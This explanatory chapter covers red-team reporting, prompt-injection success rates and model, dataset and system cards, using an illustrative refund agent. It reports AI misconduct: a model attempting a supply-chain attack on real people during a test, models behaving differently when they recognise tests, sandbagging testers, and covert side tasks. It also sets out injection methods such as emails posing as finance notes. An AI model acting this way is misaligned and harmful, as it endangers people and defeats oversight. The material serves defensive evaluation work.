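There is little direct evidence on how complete threat models are, and it isn't encouraging. In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 computer-science students apply STRIDE to a software design. Most of the threats the students reported were valid, but they missed more than half of those they should have found. Experienced engineers would probably do better, though they would also face newer and less well understood systems. For catastrophic risks, there is no reference list to check a threat model against. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that the choice and grouping of risks in broad overviews seems "fairly subjective".

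The shop can at least estimate how many threats it has missed. Suppose two teams model the refund agent separately. One finds 12 threats, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats. If it also found about half of all threats, its 10 are half of a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four that neither found. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that all threats are equally easy to spot. Two teams that start from the same OWASP list will agree more often, so the estimate will be too low.

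## What makes a red-team report informative?

The shop's testers use the threat model to decide which attacks to try. Their report should let someone who wasn't there judge how hard they tried and how far to trust the results. "Six payouts in 500 attacks" isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the six came from unrelated tricks or one that keeps working, or whether the testers spent an afternoon or a month.

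### What the testers should record

A useful report covers the ten items below. The entries for the refund agent are illustrative.

| Item | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Configuration 7c1e…, with hosted model example-3-2026-09-14 |
| Safeguards | All on in the main test; input filter off in a second run |
| Attacker's knowledge | The refund policy and the 200-euro limit, but not the system prompt |
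| Attacker's budget | Two testers for three days, with an AI model to reword emails |
| Attempts | 500, made up of 20 scenarios with 25 attempts each |
| Scoring | Success means an unjustified payment in the payment company's test log |
| Failures | Six payouts, five of them in one scenario, where emails posed as notes from the shop's finance team |
| Near misses | 15 requests for more than 200 euros, which the refund tool rejected |
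| Fixes | New input filter; a customer's second refund within 30 days goes to staff |
| Retest | New configuration d83b…; the six successful emails again, then 300 new attempts, with no payouts |

Near misses are easy to leave out because no money moved, but here they show that at least 21 emails fooled the model and that the 200-euro limit stopped most of the damage. If the shop raised the limit to 1,000 euros, some of the 15 blocked requests would go through.

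Even specialists can get the version wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports an error in the company's earlier cards. Gray Swan, a security firm that ran some of the tests, had labelled certain runs "without thinking", meaning the model answered without reasoning at length first. The models were thinking in those runs, because a default setting had changed and the test software didn't set the option itself. Testers can avoid this by recording every setting, including the ones they leave at the default.

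The model that answers may also differ from the one being tested. When a request to Fable 5.1 triggers a filter for cybersecurity content, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, this happened with 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate is the relevant one for customers, because they get both models, but it describes Opus 4.8 more than Fable 5.1. The result for Fable 5.1 alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter determined which requests the model received and may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

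Readers can just as easily misread whether safeguards were on, because the default varies even within one company. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, results include safeguards unless a section specifies otherwise. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported testing that model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production. A test without safeguards shows how much the model itself resists attacks, while a test with them is closer to what customers will experience. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with the strongest set.

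### Direct and indirect prompt injection

OpenAI distinguishes two forms of prompt injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that rank above their own, such as the system prompt. In an indirect attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or other material that reaches the model through a tool. The user may then be the victim and never see the instructions.

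In OpenAI's figures from August 2026, direct attacks succeeded far less often than indirect ones. Direct attacks written by GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and against its sister models the rates were 3.32% (Terra) and 2.94% (Luna). These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't give the probability of a breach in live use. The two test sets also differ, so the gap may overstate how much harder indirect attacks are to resist.

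Customer emails to the refund agent don't fit neatly into either definition. A trick in an email looks direct because the agent serves the sender, but it also looks indirect because the agent works for the shop, whose server fetched the email. In practice, it matters more whether the server places the email in the user's message or presents it as the output of a tool.

With Opus 5.5, that choice affects security. Anthropic reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its card. However, it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes in. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a plausible reason why attacks in pasted text are harder to defend against. A tool result is marked as coming from elsewhere, but the model can only tell where a pasted email came from by its wording.

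*Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists the handling of pasted text among the behaviours that may need changes to prompts or the harness. If the shop used this model and put emails in the user's message, good published results on tool-based attacks would not cover the route the emails take. The shop's testers should therefore send their attacks through the real mail connector instead of typing them into a chat window.

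### Success per attempt and per scenario

A scenario is one situation with one goal for the attacker, such as winning a refund for a parcel that arrived safely. The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that worked, and the rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If five of the shop's six payouts came from one scenario and the sixth came from another, its testers broke two of 20 scenarios, and their success rate was 1.2% per attempt and 10% per scenario.

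Both figures are correct, but the rate per scenario depends heavily on how many times the testers tried. In the coding test that produced the 9.26% figure for Fable 5.1, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but after 200 attempts at each scenario, at least one attempt had succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The same results can therefore look better or worse depending on whether a developer reports the rate per attempt or a critic reports the rate per scenario.

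The retest produced no payouts in 300 attempts. Suppose for now that the attempts are independent, like tosses of a coin, and that each succeeds with probability p. The chance of no successes at all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so a true rate of about 1% is still compatible with the clean result at 95% confidence. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of attempts. An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and sends 100 emails has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 63%. The shop could pass its retest and still lose money to the first persistent fraudster.

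The fixes probably helped, because if the success rate had stayed at 1.2%, there would be less than a 3% chance of seeing 300 attempts without a success. But six successes are too few to estimate the original rate precisely, and it could have been as low as 0.4%. At that rate, the retest would have about a 30% chance of finding no successes even if the fixes did nothing.

All of this assumes independence, but real attacks break that assumption in several ways. One is that some tricks work far better than others. Five of the shop's six payouts came from one scenario, which succeeded five times in 25, or 20%. Someone who found that trick would have an 89% chance of a payout within ten emails, while someone using one of the 18 failed tricks might never get one.

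Published results cluster in the same way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Many attacks evidently kept failing however often the attacker tried.

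Clustering also makes the clean retest weaker evidence. Suppose the 300 attempts consisted of 15 scenarios with 20 attempts each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the shop has closer to 15 observations than 300, and as many as 18% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable. The shop would learn much more from 300 different scenarios, although it needs some repetition to catch tricks that work only occasionally.

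Attackers also learn from their failures, so their tenth email is likely to be better than their first. Once an email works, they can reuse it. Anthropic notes that the same hidden instruction sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that follows it. But repeated attempts may attract attention. If the shop blocks senders after ten suspicious emails, few attackers will reach 100 from one address, though they can open new accounts.

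### Figures for current models

Anthropic's September card has some of the most detailed public figures. One set comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the public competition behind it, in which people wrote injection attacks against leading models. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models and grouped them into 37 scenarios. The attacker's goals include stealing private data, destroying files and making payments.

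| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Safeguards probably didn't give Anthropic an advantage in this comparison, because the Claude models ran without their specific protections against injection, while rivals' public services may have included theirs. Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attacks written for one model tend to work better on that model.

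For Fable 5.1, most successful attacks came when the model operated a graphical interface, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.0% with tools, the setting closest to the refund agent. VentureBeat reported a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Attacks always failed in a restricted coding environment, but with a graphical interface they had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An average over settings would hide these differences. The shop can't assume the 0.0% applies to its own agent, because attack success rates for the same model differed greatly between harnesses in the HarnessRisk experiment.

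These figures go out of date quickly. When Opus 5 came out, the reported success rate of attacks on it in Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and had started requiring its blocking filters to stay on during outside tests. The article based its headline on a success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported results for a different set of 110 scenarios, in which at least one attack on Opus 5 had worked in seven scenarios without safeguards and in none with safeguards.

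Digital Matters reports that Opus 5.5 ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. Fable 5.1's figures don't carry over to Claude Fable 5.2, which followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model with different safeguards, so a test report has to specify which of the two the testers used.

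OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison isn't enough to rank Astra against Claude. OpenAI's rates for Sol aren't enough to rank the models either, because they come from OpenAI's own attacks. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures and found that they didn't publish the same kinds of document. Anthropic and OpenAI had system cards, Google had a model card with a separate safety report, and Meta had no card for a closed model.

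Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attempts to extract help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against the Google model and 1.4% against OpenAI's. In those attempts, however, the attacker was the user. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can still follow instructions in a stranger's email, so the shop should look for results on indirect injection.

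### Stronger attackers

A low attack success rate may mean that the system is strong or that the attacker is weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Those earlier evaluations had tested each defence against attacks that already existed.

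Anthropic cites this work in its September card as a reason not to rely on fixed collections of attacks. It instead uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, training and human advice. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones. The September card includes results for the existing version of Shade and for a stronger one trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The figures below are for models with thinking switched on. The probes in the last column check tool results for hidden instructions as an extra safeguard.

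| Model | Earlier attacker, per attempt | Stronger attacker, per attempt | Stronger attacker, scenarios broken | Stronger attacker with probes, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |

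Opus 5's result went from 2.68% to 90.93% against a stronger attacker, with no change to the model. Opus 5 had looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it did much worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. A buyer who relied on the earlier result alone would have wrongly concluded that Opus 5 was more robust against a determined attacker.

The probes helped every model, but at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, because real attackers don't usually know the target system in advance and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That is a fair point about a company's private coding agent, but it is less reassuring for the refund agent, because anyone can place a small order and practise on the live system. Whether 200 attempts is realistic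 there depends on how the shop limits repeated complaints.

The shop can't afford to train its own Shade, but it can give its testers the source code, let them see why each attempt failed, and have them attack the new filter after it is installed. It should report replays of known attacks separately, because they are a poor guide to what a new attacker could do.

### Tests that the model recognises

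Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it notices, test results will overstate how well it behaves. Anthropic looks for signs of awareness by examining the model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits, which cover many kinds of misconduct. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) compares the results for three models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored six or more out of ten, meaning that signs of awareness were linked to something the model chose to do. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

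cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model recognises 43% of tests, always behaves well in those, and behaves normally in the others. Its true failure rate would then be the measured rate divided by 0.57, or about 1.75 times as high. For 300 clean trials, the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 1.75%.

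If a model recognised every kind of test equally often, that would be tolerable. But tests of rare and dramatic misconduct may be the easiest to recognise, and clean results would then be least reliable where they matter most.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour worse. In July, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

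Evaluators are advised to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in that case, because it might disappear once the model believes the situation is real.

The refund agent could easily distinguish a crude test, such as an email from "test1@example.com" about order number 123, from a real complaint. The testers could instead rewrite old customer emails with the personal details removed, and compare the agent's behaviour on them with its behaviour in shadow mode, where it reads real emails but can't issue refunds. If it proposes many more refunds for similar real emails, the test results are probably too favourable.

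### When an AI model does the testing

AI models now write many of the attacks and help build and score the tests. An AI tester could work below its ability without saying so, which researchers call sandbagging. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might do this even without a hidden aim, for example by writing unconvincing fraudulent emails instead of openly declining to write them.

Anthropic's threat model for misaligned models includes sandbagging, in which a model quietly holds back effort, as one of its pathways. In its September card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, found no instances of sandbagging. But the model was among the most capable the company had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes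 the absence of detected sandbagging less reassuring.

If the shop's AI tester held back, it would run 300 weak attacks and report no problems. The report could still have the correct number of attempts, correct scoring and a valid signature.

The shop could check its testers by planting a weakness in a copy of the refund agent. It could remove the copy's input filter and add a line to the prompt telling it to trust notes from the finance team. If an attacker can't get a payout from this copy, its failure against the real agent isn't evidence that the real agent is secure. The shop could also describe the same job to the AI tester as an attack and as routine quality control, then compare the success rates. A large difference would show that the wording affects the tester's effort. Human testers need the planted weakness too, since they can get bored or want the release to go ahead.

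Even a strong and honest attacker can find failures only in the situations it tries. OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing the card. The company says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

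### Reporting standards

Two proposals from 2025 would make reports easier to compare. One is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities in model reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues designed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer following the standard explains how a test relates to a threat, how the testers built and graded it, what they did to bring out the model's full ability, how the model performed, what its performance is compared with, and how the results affected decisions. The proposal includes worked examples and a three-page template.

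The shop would be most likely to forget the comparison with its human staff. The agent's six payouts would look quite good if staff wrongly approved ten of the same 500 emails, but if staff approved none, the head of operations would have to explain why the agent's convenience is worth the extra fraud.

It can be hard to explain how a red-team result affects the release decision. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on simulated influence campaigns, in which the model ran fake accounts to discourage or divide voters. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. Anthropic classified the outcome as inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the targets were simulated users. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic knew before the test that the users would be simulated, so a reader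 may wonder what score it would have treated as conclusive.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the newer model's biological tests. He agrees with Anthropic that the model falls below the next threshold, but wants to know what result would have crossed it. A red-team report is more convincing if it states that threshold beside the result, along with the date it was set.

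Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose audit cards, which cover who the evaluators were, the scope of their work, their methods, the resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. They examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

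If the refund agent's test lead reported to a head of operations who wanted the agent launched before Christmas, an audit card would reveal it. A buyer should know this, although it doesn't make the results false. STREAM would help the buyer judge the test itself. The shop would probably still have to add the attacker's budget and the retest, because a benchmark for biological knowledge doesn't involve an opponent who adapts to each fix.

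### How much to publish

If the shop keeps the attacks entirely secret, a buyer can't judge them, and other companies with the same weakness won't know to fix it. But criminals can also use a working attack. Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that worked on several models, so an email that fools the refund agent may fool other shops' agents too. Publishing its text could harm those shops even after the first shop has fixed its own agent. Published tests can also end up in training data, which spoils them, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

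Most items in the shop's report would give an attacker very little help. The shop can tell any serious buyer which version it tested, which safeguards were on, how many attempts the testers made, how they scored them and how often they succeeded. The exact emails should go only to people who need them, such as the model provider and an auditor. A general description of a successful trick, such as "emails posing as notes from the finance team", needs more care because it is a useful hint to a fraudster before the fix, though much less useful afterwards.

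Who can act on the information also matters. When Anthropic disclosed that Opus 5.5 is weaker against attacks in pasted text, it gave developers who build on the model a reason to check how their servers pass text to it. Attackers learned about the weakness too, but they usually can't control that step. Publishing the text of an attack that only the model provider can stop would help attackers immediately, while customers would have to wait for the provider to fix it.

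A developer may withhold red-team findings because publishing them would be dangerous or because they are embarrassing, and an outsider can't tell which. The developer should therefore list every item it withholds, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. Since the release manifest already contains a hash of the full report, an auditor who later receives the confidential version can check that nobody has replaced it with a more flattering one.

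## What do model, dataset and system cards tell a reader?

Few people outside a developer's organization will read its red-team report. A buyer or a customer with a complaint is more likely to see a model, dataset or system card, and nearly all cards come from the developer of the product they describe.

### The original model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. The version they presented at a conference in January 2019 has nine sections.

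| Section | Contents | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | To match known faults to the right version and spot conflicts of interest |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users; uses that are out of scope | To see where the results apply |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | To see which differences the developer looked for |
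| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | To see which kinds of error the developer counted |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | To judge whether the test resembles the reader's own situation |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups | To guess which biases the model may have learned |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | To find failures that an average hides |
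| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, countermeasures | To see which risks the developer considered |
| Caveats and recommendations | Untested groups, further tests needed | To know where the evidence stops |

A model card's metrics section covers several kinds of error because people disagree about which ones matter. The operator of a surveillance system wants it to miss few suspects, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms.

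In proposing model cards, Mitchell and colleagues objected mainly to reporting a model's performance as a single average score. Their example card covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. When they split the results by age and sex, they found that the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. They also ask for results on combinations of factors, because separate results can hide harm to people who belong to two groups at once. In a 1976 lawsuit they cite, judges reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, even though the women were white and the Black workers were men.

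An average could hide a similar problem in the refund agent. Suppose testers give it 1,000 made-up complaints and it decides 946 correctly, or 94.6%. It gets 96% of the 850 German complaints right, 95% of the 100 English ones and only 70% of the 50 Polish ones. The Polish complaints barely affect the average because there are so few, but a customer who writes in Polish is more than seven times as likely to get a wrong decision as one who writes in German.

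The intended use limits what a reader can conclude from a score. The smile detector's card lists finding smiling photos as a suitable use and judging emotions as an unsuitable one, because annotators labelled only how the faces looked. Even high accuracy on those labels is no evidence that the model can judge how people feel. Likewise, if none of the shop's 1,000 test complaints mentions an injury, the 94.6% score doesn't show how the agent would handle a complaint that does.

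### Datasheets for datasets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. Their questions fall into seven groups:

- **Motivation:** who created the dataset, why, and who paid. This exposes funding interests.
- **Composition:** what each record represents, which groups of people appear, and what is missing, wrong or confidential. A user needs this to decide whether the data suits the task.
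- **Collection:** how and when the creators got the data, and whether the people in it knew and agreed. This matters for privacy, and helps others build a similar dataset.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators changed. If they reduced each text to an unordered set of words, for example, nobody can use the data to study word order.
- **Uses:** what others have done with the data, and which tasks to avoid.
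- **Distribution:** who may have the data and under what restrictions.
- **Maintenance:** who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

Gebru and colleagues tested draft questions with product teams at two large technology companies. Teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They oppose automating the answers because they want a dataset's creators to think about the dataset while they can still change it.

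The shop would benefit from writing a datasheet for its test complaints. To answer the questions about composition, someone would have to count the complaints in each language and would notice that only 50 are in Polish. With so few, the agent's true accuracy in Polish could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The shop could then write more Polish complaints before the test instead of explaining the gap afterwards.

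Later templates kept much of this structure. *Data Cards* (2022), a template from Google, has separate boxes for suitable and unsuitable uses. These boxes cover only known uses, since nobody could list every possible one.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a study of public datasets, found that publishers documented uses most fully, followed by motivation, and were least thorough about how they had collected and processed the data. This gap matters because users can open a dataset to see what it contains, but usually can't work out where the records came from or what was removed.

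Gebru and colleagues say datasheets are not meant as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". For example, the shop could write in good faith that it had removed every customer's name from its test emails when some names remained.

### From models to systems

A card that described only the weights would be identical for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one model but have different safeguards. A user could still get very different answers from the two, and Anthropic gives everyone access to Fable but requires organisations to apply for Mythos.

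System cards cover both the model and the system around it, and can include the model card. Sidhpurwala and colleagues divide a system card into an overview with intended uses, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations and biases. They propose adding a running list of the safety flaws the developer has fixed, each with an identifier like those security researchers use for software vulnerabilities.

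Companies write system cards for different readers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 from Meta, on systems such as the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta wrote these for ordinary users, and they explain which signals affect the ranking and what users can control. Microsoft publishes similar documents, called Transparency Notes, for its Copilot products.

The cards for frontier models are much more technical. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents that leading developers had published by late 2025.

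| Developer and model | Main emphasis | Topics that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 | Behaviour of the whole system | Risks from agents, cheating on tasks, studies of the model's internal workings, model welfare |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Safety tests | Red-teaming by several outside organisations, biological and cyber risks, deception, flattery, system-level protections |
| Google, Gemini 3 | The model and how Google made it | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests, frontier risks |

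The table lists what each company's card emphasizes, so a card may also cover topics missing from its row. For the shop, Anthropic's card would have been the most useful of the three on agents, and Google's would have been the most useful on where the model came from.

All three companies have released newer models since then. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still concentrates on the whole system. Its sections, which Mowshowitz reviews in turn, range from a summary of training to tests for catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, safeguards, agents and model welfare. The card also includes a report by METR on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers alignment, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring, and has about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares such documents. Google has tended to split this material between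 a model card and a separate safety report, so a reader who opens only the model card may miss much of the safety evidence.

Longer cards can omit information that was in the short original. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed, although the system card runs to 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, is by someone who routinely reads these cards and still admits to skipping parts, and few buyers will be more thorough.

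### A card for the refund agent

The shop can manage with one page. All entries below are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent, configuration d83b…, built on example-3-2026-09-14 |
| Intended use | Emails about delivery and refunds for consumer orders |
| Out of scope | Claims about injuries or dangerous products; the tests included none, and staff handle them |
| Authority | Reads orders, sends replies, pays refunds of up to 200 euros without approval |
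| Safeguards | Input filter; refunds only to the original card; staff review of a customer's second refund within 30 days |
| Results | Correct decisions on 94.6% of 1,000 test complaints: 96% in German, 95% in English, 70% in Polish |
| Known failure | The agent often refuses valid claims in Polish; staff recheck these refusals every working day |
| Attacks | No payouts in 300 attempts; details in the red-team report |
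| Model card | Link to the provider's card |
| Complaints | Address of the customer service manager, who replies within two working days |

The description of the known failure is useful because it specifies the group, the type of mistake and what the shop does about it. A warning that "the agent may make mistakes in some languages" would be true of almost any system and too vague to act on.

The shop cannot rely on the card's out-of-scope entry to keep injury emails away from the refund agent. A software company that reads "not for medical use" can decide not to buy a model, but the shop's customers will write about injuries whether or not the shop planned for it. Unless the server recognises these emails and forwards them to staff, "staff handle them" is an assumption, and the shop should record it as one in the threat model.

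### What developers leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
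| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Keyword searches can miss limitations listed under unusual headings, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The evaluation sections also tended to give one score for a whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to end. Of the sections on uses, only 8.1% discussed uses to avoid.

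Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Over the next three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. Better cards may therefore attract users, although a download doesn't show that anyone read the section on limitations.

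In late 2025, Mamirov and colleagues analysed 100 Hugging Face cards for a range of model types. More than 90% covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned bias or out-of-scope uses, often superficially. The higher figures don't prove that cards have improved since 2022, because the 100 selected cards may not represent the whole site. Even within the sample, cards are difficult to compare because they used 947 different section names, with usage information appearing under 97 of them.

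*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had fields specific to safety, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. The safety figure is probably too high, because the analysis relied on keywords and the researchers found that many safety sections contained only disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without a test method or an observed failure.

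Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much these cards covered safety and governance. Liang and colleagues had found fuller cards among the most downloaded models, but they compared popular models with the whole site, including many obscure ones. Among popular models, the developer's habits seem to matter more than demand. Meta's and Google's cards contained more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. For a buyer, a high download count is not a reliable sign of good documentation.

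Chae and colleagues also point to a gap in what cards record about a model's origins. Developers often train one model on another's outputs or feedback, but rarely disclose this in a standard way. A buyer then can't tell whether a model inherited a weakness, or its way of refusing requests, from an earlier model. The researchers propose a "safety card" that records this history, how the developer trained the model to behave, and tests of its behaviour in use.

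The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on all the information they disclose about a leading model, so it covers more than cards. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Many described their tests, but not in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a reader can't rule out that a high test score came partly from memorised answers.

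Some of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores are for older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they aren't grades for the cards of late 2026.

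xAI's results show how much a total depends on the choice of fields. It scored 14 out of 100 in the index, but Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best companies, with about 80%. They gave 45% of the total to safety tests and critical risks and only 15% to data. The index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. The methods differed too, since Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search for and grade public documents, while a research team scored the index. A buyer should therefore look up the few fields that matter for the purchase and ignore the total.

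### Evaluation Cards

Even a card with every section filled in may contain scores that a reader can't interpret. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a tool that collects test results from public sources and shows what information is missing about each one. The tool combines existing databases of test runs, benchmark descriptions and facts about models, so developers don't have to fill in another form.

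The tool first identifies what a score refers to. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a version of that benchmark, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The tool then adds four signals.

| Signal | What it checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the basic settings for a rerun | Ignores hardware and random seeds |
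| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark have an entry | "adequacy not rigor" |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outside party reported the score | Relies on the reporter's own description |
| Comparability | Whether setups or reporters differ by more than 5% | Ignores chance variation |

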